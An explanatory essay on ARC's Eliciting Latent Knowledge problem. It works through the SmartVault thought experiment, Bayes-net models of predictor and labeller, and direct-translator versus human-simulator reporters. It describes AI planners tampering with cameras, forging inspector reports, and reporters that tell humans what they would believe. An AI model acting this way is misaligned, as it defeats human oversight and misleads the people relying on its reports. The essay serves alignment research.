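# The SmartVault thought experiment and the Bayes-net picture of what an AI knows

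## What is the SmartVault, and how do tampered cameras fool the people who train it?

The SmartVault is a thought experiment about an AI that is meant to guard a diamond but can win its trainers' approval without guarding it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published that December. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes ARC as a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI, and he announced in *returning to arc* (2026) that he was back as its executive director. His co-author Mark Xu worked at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy.

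The problem in the report's title, ELK for short, is how to train a model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot see. In the SmartVault, the fact is whether a diamond is still in a room, and the people have only a camera to check.

A model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training means running the model on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are (the *loss*), and adjusting the values to reduce it. Gradient descent is the standard way to calculate these adjustments. A *predictor* is a model trained to forecast what a camera will show. It needs no human teacher, because its forecasts can be checked against the later footage. Judging whether an outcome is good does require a person, called a *labeller*, who watches the video. Between a model's input and its output are intermediate values that nobody set by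 hand. Some of them may represent things the model does not observe directly, such as the position of a thief behind a pillar, and these make up its *latent state*. A *reporter* is a part added to the predictor that reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language.

### The planning loop

The SmartVault is an imagined building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors, traps and so on) that, in the right combination, can defeat even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so they build an AI to do it.

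The AI's predictor takes in past footage and a candidate plan, which is a sequence of actuator commands, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out the plan. A human watches this predicted video and rates it. The human doesn't need to follow the plan, which is usually too intricate to understand, because anyone can see whether the video ends with a diamond on a pedestal. A second model learns from many such ratings to predict the rating a human would give, so humans don't have to watch every video. A search procedure then runs candidate plans through both models and picks the one with the best predicted rating, which the vault executes.

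Engineers call this general design model-based reinforcement learning. The simplest search would be brute force, trying every plan in turn. Christiano and colleagues mention more realistic methods and acknowledge that a real system would repeatedly act, observe and replan instead of committing to one plan at the start. They think neither complication affects the argument, which seems right.

The diamond itself appears nowhere in the loop. Predicted pixels go in, a predicted rating comes out, and the search keeps whatever scores well. On a night when a thief breaks in, a plan can lead to any of these outcomes:

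| Outcome | On the pedestal | On the video | Rating from the video alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | A diamond | Good |
| The thief gets away in plain view | Nothing | An empty pedestal | Bad |
| The thief gets away and the video hides it | A fake, or nothing | A diamond | Good |

A stopped thief and a hidden theft produce the same video, so they earn the same rating.

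The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The camera still works perfectly and records light from the object on the pedestal, but that object is now the fake. With a false feed, the camera no longer records light from the pedestal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers, the thief does this by taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens. *Tampering*, in the broad sense that covers both cases, is any event that makes the sensors show a good outcome whatever is really happening.

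It is tempting to read the photograph as a story about a thief who outwits an AI. Astral Codex Ten warns against this. The AI may be perfectly capable of stopping the thief. What matters is that letting the thief tape up the photograph earns as good a score as stopping the robbery, and an AI may also hit on the same trick unaided. (The AI in that retelling learns from rewards in simulated break-ins, where ARC's searches over predicted videos. In both versions the score follows the picture.)

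### Why a search turns up tampering

The search cannot distinguish a hidden theft from a stopped thief, but this alone does not show that it will pick the hidden theft. As a made-up example, suppose there are a million candidate plans. Two stop the thief, fifty let the theft happen but produce a clean video, and the other 999,948 end with an empty pedestal visible on the video. The rating model rejects those 999,948 and gives the remaining 52 the same high rating, so a random pick among the 52 has a 50/52, or 96%, chance of being tampering.

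In this example, only one plan in 20,000 involves tampering, but selecting plans whose video looks good raises that proportion. If *g* plans do the job and *t* plans tamper, the chance of picking one that tampers is *t*/(*t* + *g*), regardless of the size of the original pool.

Better sensors reduce *t*. If a second camera and a pressure plate under the pedestal expose 45 of the fifty tampering plans, the chance of losing the diamond falls to 5/7, which is still 71%. Even if only one tampering plan goes undetected, the chance is one in three. But *g* can shrink as well. Against a cleverer thief, perhaps only one plan in the million works, and then five tampering plans bring the chance back up to 83%.

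The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* says that the danger arises in a real case if tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal. A comment on the Center's announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, gives a reason to expect that tampering will eventually be easier. Corrupting the sensors to show success stays about equally hard whatever the task, while actually doing the task gets harder as people set more ambitious ones.

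This is only an intuition, and it may well be false when the burglar is unsophisticated and the camera is well built. The random pick is also a simplification. The Alignment Research Center observes that it is much easier to protect sensors against random actions than against a powerful AI. A competent planner proposes coherent actions, which are more likely than random ones both to do the job and to tamper with the sensors. Searching for the single highest-rated plan could be even worse than picking at random among plans with good ratings, because a real arrest may leave dust in the air and a camera knocked askew, while a forged feed can look as clean as the raters like.

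### More cameras, and people at the door

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering *t*. The people training the AI can point cameras at other cameras, have raters pay closer attention, or send someone to look at the vault in person.

Christiano and colleagues agree that a careful owner should install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. Whether a given AI can fool a given set of sensors is an empirical question, and the answer may change as the AI becomes more capable. ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case. They also object that an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself has built something that searches for ways to fool its owner, and is relying on that search to fail. They don't think avoiding such systems is enough either, because if this kind of planning turns out to be very effective, someone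 will have strong incentives to deploy it despite the risks.

ARC treats a human inspector who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In the worst case, the SmartVault, probably acting with other AI systems, incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. Xu described an extreme case in an interview with Filan (2023), in which one surviving human is shut in a box with access to every sensor that people ever made and cannot tell from any of them whether everyone else is dead.

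Several researchers responded to the report by proposing cleverer uses of sensors, and *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), responds to each in turn. One proposal is to leave some sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings only to the labellers. ARC replies that the AI may work out where the extra sensors are, by noticing them or by learning from the owner's past behaviour. A reporter that merely imitates human judgement could then imitate the judgement of a human who also sees the extra readings.

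A more ambitious proposal trains the predictor to forecast any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people can ask about sensors they never installed. But every training example involves a sensor that exists, so when the predictor is given a description of one that doesn't, it may infer that someone typed something strange into the dataset. A second problem is that if the AI tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with the imaginary one too, so a false reading is arguably the correct prediction of what that sensor would have shown.

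People could also run experiments afterwards, for instance by building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. ARC's counterexample is an army of tiny machines that has dismantled the contents of the room and imitates them on demand. If someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the crack and the yolk. An AI that helps to design the experiment might also propose one that itself tampers, which would produce alarming evidence in any room, whether or not it had been tampered with before. Counting steps may not separate the two cases, even if revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new tampering. The post gives an illustrative rule on which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps could then be undone in 10. But tampering that took 3,100 steps would need 300 to undo, more than the 200 steps that new tampering could take,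 so the most thoroughly corrupted room would pass the test.

The Alignment Research Center claims only that these strange stories are possible and does not estimate their probability. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes a decent case that held-out sensors probably do catch tampering by the planner itself. Faking a reading that does not affect the score takes resources, and the planner will not do it if it could use those resources toward its goals. An outside thief who wants to fool the owner is harder to catch this way, because the thief has good reason to fake all the sensors.

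ARC's later post on distinguishing mechanisms is also more favorable to hardened sensors than the original report. ARC points out that people can use other AI systems to design and attack the sensors. People also need only decide, by a very conservative standard, whether a given record of actions and observations *could* be the product of tampering, so the sensors don't have to sound the alarm reliably. The post still raises two worries. First, a "sensor reading" is ultimately whatever lands in a dataset in some data centre, which leaves many opportunities to interfere after the camera has recorded the scene. Second, a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents them, seems unstable.

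I take the upshot to be fairly limited.

 

ARC's counterexamples undermine the hope that cameras will always be enough, but someone guarding an actual diamond could accept all of them and still buy the second camera.

### In what sense the predictor knows

ARC's alternative is to get the answer from the predictor. This can work only if the predictor contains the answer, and there is a simple argument that it does. If a plan ends with old footage looping on the camera feed while the thief walks out, a predictor that treated the camera as working would wrongly forecast video of an empty pedestal. To forecast the looped footage correctly, the predictor must represent, somewhere in its computation, that the feed no longer depends on the room.

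Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and give informal criteria for it rather than a formal definition. Roughly, a model "knows" a fact if some feature of its computation tracks that fact, and this tracking is part of why the model achieves low loss. The predictor can meet these criteria without being conscious of anything or having a word for "tampering".

The argument is persuasive but not a proof, and ARC later described a way it could fail. The Fermat test for prime numbers picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a* to the power *n* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and nothing in the test's computation distinguishes them. A predictor might likewise forecast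 a clean video without any internal value that marks whether the diamond or the tampering is responsible. Even a perfectly honest reporter would then have no information about the cause to report.

The Alignment Research Center calls this an extremely weird situation, since it would mean that the AI had only a tenuous understanding of what was in the room. The analogy is also imperfect, because better primality tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Still, the post gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The intuition that the predictor knows what is in the room seems safe enough for ARC's story of a thief, a fake and a pedestal, but it is less safe as a general law.

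Suppose the predictor does know whether the diamond is still there, and an honest reporter reads its latent state. For each plan, the raters now see the predicted video and an answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the plan stops the thief, the answer is yes. If the thief gets away in plain view, the answer is no, which the raters could see for themselves. If the theft is hidden, the answer is also no, and the raters change their rating from good to bad. They do not have to find out how the thief hid the theft or whether the AI was "trying" to deceive them, because the question is only about whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

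In the invented example, an honest reporter eliminates all fifty tampering plans and leaves the two that work. But the reporter has to be very reliable, because a search will find plans it gets wrong, just as it finds plans that fool the cameras. If the reporter wrongly answers "yes" for one tampering plan in ten, five get through, and the chance of picking a tampering plan is again 71%, the same as with the extra sensors.

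The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault so that humans can follow everything that happens, including occasional clumsy attempts at tampering, and the answers they are confident in become the training data. This may not produce a reporter that is also honest on hard cases, because a reporter that always gives the answer a human viewer would believe does equally well on the easy ones.

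### Plain questions

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outside solutions, asks for a reporter that honestly answers "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. The reporter does not have to answer everything. The report calls these questions *narrow*, meaning that they already make sense to the human who asks them and that their answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was going on.

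The outcome in a test case has to be clear, but the method can be obscure. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Cotra explained that a thief might use technology no human could follow, even with an explanation, but people would still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. A robbery in which the thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs is therefore a fair test. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with fresh carbon over many years would not be a fair test, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the original diamond is still there.

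The same distinction applies to questions about why things look as they do. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. They would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because the human asking had no more detailed one in mind. In a second case, Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts and produces the word for him. Saying that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school would be plainly false, because the human had a definite explanation in mind and it was wrong.

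ARC restricts itself to plain questions partly because nobody can then excuse a training strategy's failure by disputing what the question meant. ARC also suspects that plain questions may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people alive, well and free to think, people can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. And once it has become unclear whether the people on camera are safe, something has already gone wrong, so answering unclear cases correctly matters less.

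Some readers of the announcement were not satisfied with this. Charlie Steiner objected that what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how humans divide the world into categories, and that a search under enough pressure will find the cases where those categories matter. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could have an unambiguous answer if no set of observations would reveal it. ARC's side replied that one can construct toy universes, with every rule known, in which the diamond is definitely gone but no action available to a human would show it. That seems a good answer to Kumar. Steiner's objection is harder to dismiss, because the search in the example selects whatever scores well, however rare it is. A cautious rater could reject every plan for which the answer is unclear, but would first need a reporter that flags those plans.

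For the plain cases, Christiano and colleagues set out what someone must show before an answer counts as a failure of ELK:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict what humans would say about essentially any hypothetical case that clarifies the terms.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete in the world, and the situation is a central example and not a borderline one.
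3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The likeliest case is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its answer denies that the event took place.

A convincing fake on the pedestal meets all of these conditions. A model that can predict human sentences about diamonds, and about things being "still in the room", understands the question. The diamond is no longer in the building, so "yes" is wrong on any reading. The predicted video shows a diamond only because the plan puts a fake there, so the prediction depends on the swap that a "yes" answer rules out.

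The third condition is difficult to apply because it concerns what happens inside the predictor. ARC has no definition of knowledge, so it leaves people to judge each case, and argues that the current failures are too blatant for the definition to matter. But even a blatant case needs some account of how the predictor gets from a plan to a video, so ARC supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of linked variables.

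## What does it mean to picture the AI and the human as Bayes nets?

A Bayes net compactly describes how likely each combination of a set of facts is, by recording which facts depend directly on which others and how strongly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in 1985. ARC imagines one Bayes net inside the predictor and another in the labeller's head, because anyone who has both nets can calculate what the predictor expects a plan to do and what the labeller would conclude from the resulting video.

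The predictor is a neural network, and ARC doesn't propose building it out of probability tables. Christiano and colleagues suppose only that it might work like a Bayes net inside. A training method meant for the worst case has to handle that possibility, however unlikely it is.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each *node* of a Bayes net is a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, with a set of possible values. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and the first is called a *parent* of the second. The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only one list of probabilities.

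Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the nodes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". With ten yes-or-no variables, a full list of combinations has 1,024 entries. If no variable has more than three parents, the tables of a Bayes net need at most 80 entries. The net needs fewer entries because some arrows are missing, and missing arrows are claims of independence. Once you know the values of a node's parents, learning the values of other nodes upstream doesn't help you predict it.

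In the vault, the arrows naturally run from causes to effects. The plan moves the locks, the locks stop the thief or fail to, and the camera records the result. Bayes nets don't require arrows to represent causes, since a net with an arrow from "fire" to "smoke" can encode exactly the same probabilities as one with an arrow from "smoke" to "fire".

### Why inference is hard

*Inference* means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the others. The most direct method is to list every complete assignment that agrees with the observations, compute each one's probability with the product formula, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining that the predictor does this, although they consider some approximate method more realistic. The list doubles in length with each unobserved yes-or-no variable,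 so 100 of them produce about 10³⁰ assignments.

Generating an example from the net is much easier. You start by picking a value for each node that has no parents, at random according to its table, then follow the arrows down, with one look-up per node. Predicting effects from causes is easy for the same reason. You fix the plan at the top, run the net forward a thousand times, and count how often the diamond survives.

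Going from effects back to causes is harder, because you have to find the hidden values that would explain what you saw. You could run the net forward many times and keep only the runs that match the observation. But with 2^1,000,000 possible videos, the example figure Christiano and colleagues use, an exact match might never turn up.

A cleverer method can help with some nets, but probably not with all of them. The logic puzzle 3-SAT shows why. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three yes-or-no variables (for example, "x is true, or y is false, or z is true"). The puzzle can be written as a Bayes net with a fair coin for each variable, a node for each condition that records whether its three coins satisfy it, and a chain of nodes that records whether all the conditions so far are satisfied. With *n* coins,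 the probability that the last node in the chain is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. A fast way to compute that probability would therefore also be a fast way to solve the puzzle and count its solutions.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so a fast method for all Bayes nets would yield a fast method for 3-SAT and many other problems for which nobody has found one. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved a similar result for approximate inference with a guaranteed limit on the error. Both results concern the worst case. If the arrows form something close to a tree, you can sum out the variables one at a time, and the work stays manageable.

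Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis supported a stronger claim, that exact inference needs exponential time in the worst case, because it held that 3-SAT does. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time and also counts the solutions. Exact inference is still NP-hard, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to argue that it needs exponential time. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for the same problem is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

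### The two nets

In ARC's test case, the two nets share three outer nodes: the first part of the video, the plan, and the second part of the video, which shows what happened after the vault carried out the plan. They differ in the hidden nodes between those three.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supposes that the predictor's Bayes net and the human's both reflect the same underlying reality. The predictor's hidden nodes can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. In one of ARC's examples, the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, while the human has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". ARC notes that a realistic human net would be messier, since there isn't always exactly one diamond whose location is in question.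 Labellers also differ in what they understand, so "the human's Bayes net" stands for an informal combination of all their nets.

The predictor and the labeller also start from different observations:

| | Predictor | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | First video, plan | First video, plan, second video |
| Infers | Hidden nodes and second video | Hidden nodes |
| Produces | Probabilities for the second video | An answer to a question |

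To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first video and the plan. It then computes a *joint distribution* over everything else, meaning a probability for each combination of values of the remaining nodes. Finally it adds up the combinations that lead to each possible second video. If *a* is the plan, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two videos, and *h* stands for all the hidden nodes together, the forecast is

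P(v₂ | v₁, a) = Σₕ P(h, v₂ | v₁, a)

where the sum runs over every way the hidden facts could be. A forecast therefore involves inference in both directions. The predictor has to work back from the first video to what is in the room, and then forward from the room and the plan to the second video.

The formula also gives a more exact version of the earlier argument that the predictor "knows" about tampering. If the predictor gives a high probability to a video of a diamond because a thief is going to tamper with the camera, most of that sum must come from combinations of hidden values in which the tampering happens.

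The training data includes the second video, so a labeller does not have to predict it. The labeller fixes all three outer nodes, infers all the hidden nodes, and answers a question using only the relevant ones. In ARC's illustration, the human's hidden nodes are h₁, h₂ and so on, and answering the example question requires only h₃ and h₄.

### A vault small enough to calculate

An invented net with two hidden facts is enough to show how the predictor and the human can disagree. Every case starts with the same first video, of a diamond on its pedestal, so the calculation can leave that video out. What remains is the plan and these variables:

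- **D** is 1 if the diamond is in the vault at the end, and 0 if it is gone.
- **C** is 1 if the camera feed is genuine, and 0 if it is false.
- **V** is the second video, which either shows a diamond (a "clean" video) or doesn't.

The camera covers the whole vault, and a false feed always shows a diamond. The video is therefore clean if D = 1 or C = 0, and shows no diamond only if D = 0 and C = 1. Arrows run from the plan to D and to C, and from both of these to V. No arrow connects D and C, so they are independent given the plan, and the product formula becomes

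P(D, C, V | plan) = P(D | plan) × P(C | plan) × P(V | D, C)

The human can't follow the details of an exotic plan, so the human's tables have the same numbers for every plan. The predictor has a node for the diamond's position, with four possible values, where the human has D. For a plain plan, such as locking the door, the predictor agrees with the human: it gives 0.50 to the two positions inside the vault taken together, and 0.01 to a false feed. For an exotic plan its numbers are very different:

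| | Human, any plan | Predictor, exotic plan |
|---|---|---|
| False feed (C = 0) | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Diamond in the vault (D = 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| … on the pedestal | – | 0.04 |
| … elsewhere in the vault | – | 0.01 |
| Diamond gone (D = 0) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| … in the thief's bag | – | 0.15 |
| … out on the street | – | 0.80 |

The video shows no diamond only if the diamond is gone and the feed is genuine, so the chance of a clean video is one minus the chance that both are true. For the human, the chance of both is 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.495, which makes the chance of a clean video 0.505. For the predictor under the exotic plan, the chance of both is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which makes the chance of a clean video 0.9525. The predictor therefore assigns a much higher probability to a clean video than the human does, even though it assigns only a 0.05 probability to the diamond being in the vault.

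The predictor's full joint distribution shows where its confidence comes from:

| Diamond's position | False feed | Genuine feed |
|---|---|---|
| On the pedestal | 0.0380 | 0.0020 |
| Elsewhere in the vault | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |
| In the thief's bag | 0.1425 | 0.0075 (no diamond on video) |
| Out on the street | 0.7600 | 0.0400 (no diamond on video) |

The six entries with a clean video add up to 0.9525, and 0.76 of that is a single scenario in which the diamond is out on the street while a false feed plays.

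Now suppose a labeller watches a clean second video. In the human's net, three combinations could have produced it:

| Combination | Before watching | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, feed genuine | 0.495 | 0.980 |
| Diamond in the vault, feed false | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Diamond gone, feed false | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The middle column adds up to 0.505, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. The labeller needs only D to answer whether the diamond is in the vault, and says yes with probability 0.990. Whether the feed is false depends only on C, and the labeller puts the chance of that at 0.020. If the video had shown no diamond, only one combination would have remained, and the labeller would have been certain that the diamond was gone.

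Once the labeller has watched the video, whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the feed was false are no longer independent. If the labeller then learns from another source that the feed was false, the video stops being evidence about the diamond, and the probability that the diamond is in the vault drops from 0.990 back to 0.50. The labeller's tables don't depend on the plan, so these numbers are the same whether the plan was to lock the door or one nobody could understand. A reporter that uses the predictor's hidden nodes has different information from one that repeats the labeller's reasoning.

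### From tables to a neural network

Gradient descent can't adjust an imagined diagram, so Christiano and colleagues make the setup concrete by describing the predictor as a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network design with hidden variables. Kingma and Welling (2013) developed this design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* for cases where exact inference takes too much computation.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) treats this kind of model as a Bayes net in which neural networks replace the probability tables. A table needs a row for every combination of the parents' values, which is impractical if a parent is a video. A neural network can take the video as input and compute the probabilities directly.

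ARC's version puts everything hidden into a single latent *z*, which is a list of numbers. In its code, "before" and "after" are the first and second videos, and "action" is the plan. The predictor consists of three networks that the training adjusts together:

- The *prediction* network reads the first video and the plan, and gives a distribution over z, written p(z | before, action). This is the *prior*, or what the model expects before the outcome is in.
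- The *posterior* network also reads the second video, and gives a revised distribution, written q(z | before, action, after).
- The *observation* network reads z alone, and gives the probabilities of possible second videos, written p(after | z).

The prediction and posterior networks also follow the product formula, because they generate the entries of z one at a time, with each entry depending on those before it. The posterior network infers causes from effects, which is the hard direction of inference. It learns to compute a good approximation of the posterior distribution over z directly from the videos and the plan, without listing every possible z.

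Ideally, training would maximise log p(after | before, action), the log of the probability that the model gives to the video that really followed. Computing this exactly means summing over every possible z. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed it, the *evidence lower bound*:

log p(after | before, action) ≥ E[log p(after | z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here E is the average over values of z drawn from the posterior q, and p in the last term is the prior. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, and is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

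The inequality follows from Bayes' rule, by which p(after | before, action) equals the prior probability of z times p(after | z), divided by the exact posterior probability of z. Taking logs and averaging over draws from q gives the right-hand side plus the divergence of q from the exact posterior. That divergence is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The gap shrinks as the posterior network better approximates exact inference.

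The training loss is the lower bound with its sign reversed:

loss = KL(q ‖ p) − E[log p(after | z)]

The first term penalizes having to revise expectations after seeing the second video, and the second penalizes a z that fails to account for that video. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, reducing one penalty tends to increase the other. *Empirical Variational Autoencoder* (2026) explains that the prior there is usually a fixed bell curve, so a z that captures more detail moves further from it. In ARC's version, the prior is a network that takes the first video and the plan as input, so it can reduce the first penalty by learning to predict what will happen.

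In the small vault, let z record the diamond's position and the state of the feed, and suppose the exotic plan leads to a clean video. An exact posterior keeps the six combinations that give a clean video and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Every z drawn from it reproduces the video with certainty, so the second term of the loss is zero. The first term is log(1/0.9525), or 0.049 using natural logarithms. A model with the human's tables would have a loss of log(1/0.505), or 0.683, on the same video. When the video shows no diamond, the predictor's loss is higher than the human's, at 3.05 against 0.70. But if the predictor's numbers are right, such videos are rare, and its average loss on exotic plans is 0.19 against the human's 0.68. Training on enough exotic plans therefore favours the predictor's tables.

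ARC's pseudocode does not quite match the standard loss. It draws the z that goes to the observation network from the prior, where the standard bound draws it from the posterior, and it also appears to take the divergence in the opposite order. These look like slips, because the accompanying text says that the code optimises the standard bound. *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022), a tutorial, gives the usual form for a model with inputs, with z drawn from the posterior and the divergence running from posterior to prior. One corrected training step is:

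1. Take a clip from the data, consisting of a first video, a plan and a second video.
2. Compute the prior from the first video and the plan, and the posterior from all three.
3. Draw z from the posterior, and find the log-probability that the observation network gives to the real second video.
4. Subtract this from KL(posterior ‖ prior) to get the loss, and adjust all three networks to reduce it.

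Without the correction, training would favour a z from which the reporter could not learn which outcome occurred. In the code as printed, the posterior affects only the divergence, which the posterior network can reduce to zero by copying the prior and ignoring the second video. The printed loss also penalises a z that specifies what happened. On the exotic plan, 4.75% of draws from the prior describe a vault in which the camera would show no diamond. If the real video is clean, it has zero probability given those draws, so the loss is infinite. The model would get a lower loss by leaving the outcome out of z and having the observation network assign probability 0.9525 to a clean video every time.

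The reporter is another network, which reads the latent state z. During training, z comes from the posterior, and a human who has the plan and both videos grades the reporter's answer, giving a good one a loss of zero. During planning there is no second video yet, so z comes from the prior. The observation network turns z into a predicted video, and the reporter answers questions about the same z. Each z is one definite way that things might turn out, so estimating a probability requires many draws. Of 10,000 draws for the exotic plan, about 9,525 would produce a clean video.

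Even the corrected loss does not force z to contain the diamond's position. Suppose z were a single bit, recording only whether the second video is clean, and the prediction network gave "clean" a probability of 0.9525. The loss on the clean clip would again be 0.049, the same as when z described the whole vault. The prediction network would still have to compute that the feed was going to be false, but only in its intermediate values, and it would pass on only the result. ARC's test case assumes a predictor whose z holds the hidden nodes. With a one-bit z, a reporter would have to read the prediction network's intermediate values to determine where the diamond went.

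## How does a reporter that translates differ from one that imitates a human?

Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a reporter might answer questions. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's hidden nodes into the human's hidden nodes and answers from the result. A *human simulator* takes only the videos and the plan from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The two give the same answers in cases that people understand. If a thief takes the diamond but the video doesn't show the theft, only the direct translator reports it.

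### Translating node by node

The direct translator relies on the assumption that each node in the human's net is a function of some of the nodes in the predictor's. It applies these functions to fill in the human's nodes, then answers the question from whichever nodes a human would have used.

In ARC's example of a predictor with a node for every point in space, the function that fills in the human's single node for the diamond's location is a loop:

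1. Go through the points and find the diamond.
2. Check which of the human's options covers that location.
3. Set the human's node to that option.

For the option "inside a robber's pack", the function must also read the points around the diamond, because the pack moves. No step uses the second video, so a false feed that shows the vault stopping the robber doesn't change the answer.

The human simulator carries over only the nodes for the first video, the plan and the predicted second video, then fills in everything else by running the human's own inference. It therefore reports what the human would believe after watching, while the direct translator reports what the human should believe given what the predictor has inferred.

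*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier post on the same problem, puts the contrast in symbols. Let s′ be a complete history of events in the AI's model of the world, and s a history in the human's model. O′(s′) and O(s) are the observations, such as a video, that these histories would produce. The intended reporter uses a map c from the AI's histories to the human's. A reporter that imitates a human in effect uses another map:

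c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The map c\* keeps only the observations from the AI's history and returns the human's probabilities for the histories that could have produced them. Suppose REAL′ is a history with a cat in the room, and FAKE′ is one where someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c sends REAL′ to the human's REAL and FAKE′ to the human's FAKE. The two histories produce the same video, so c\* sends both of them to REAL.

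Even a perfect translation c discards information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's doesn't, the translated history includes Alice's cough but not its cause. The post tentatively accepts this loss, on the grounds that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand. For example, if tiny machines were biasing people's decisions, the human's nodes would show a series of apparently random events that all favoured the same outcome, and people could notice that pattern without understanding the machines.

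### Both reporters in the small vault

The translation is very short in the invented vault with two hidden facts. "On the pedestal" and "elsewhere in the vault" become D = 1, "in the thief's bag" and "out on the street" become D = 0, and the state of the feed carries over unchanged. The human simulator receives the plan and the video and applies the human's tables. For the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", the two reporters give these probabilities of "yes":

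| Plan | Second video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Clean | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Plain | No diamond | 0% | 0% |
| Exotic | Clean | 5.2% | 99.0% |
| Exotic | No diamond | 0% | 0% |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a clean video follows an exotic plan. The direct translator uses the predictor's probabilities and puts the chance that the diamond stayed at 0.05/0.9525, or 5.2%. The human simulator uses the human's probabilities and puts it at 0.50/0.505, or 99.0%. The video barely changes the direct translator's answer, which was 5.0% without it, because the predictor assigns a high probability to a clean video whether or not the diamond stayed. After the same video, the direct translator puts the chance of a false camera feed at 99.7%, and the human simulator puts it at 2.0%.

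The disagreement would change which plan the search picks. Before the vault acts, each reporter estimates a plan's chance of success by averaging its answers over the predictor's possible outcomes. For the plain plan, both averages are 50%. For the exotic plan, the direct translator's average is 5%. The human simulator answers 99.0% whenever the predicted video is clean, which happens 95.25% of the time, so its average is 94.3%. A search that relied on the human simulator would choose the exotic plan, and the owner would again be rewarding tampering.

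Training on cases that people understand can't separate the two reporters. In the small vault, those cases are the plain plans, where the predictor's tables agree with the human's. Both reporters give the same answers on these plans and have the same loss, and adding more plain plans would not change this. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, which reproduces them, because a label is the last step in a chain of causes. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes this chain as running from the object, through someone's perception of it, to the press of a button.

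If the labels are perfect, it is unclear which reporter gradient descent would find. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* says that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect models to generalise by honestly reporting what they believe. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, so putting this into words may be the most natural way to answer. But the post also notes that an AI that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, while it may need new machinery to translate its own internal states. Christiano and colleagues don't think the danger depends on such reuse, since a reporter could learn to model humans by itself. They also consider penalising the reporter's size or computation, which might favour the direct translator but is a separate remedy from better data.

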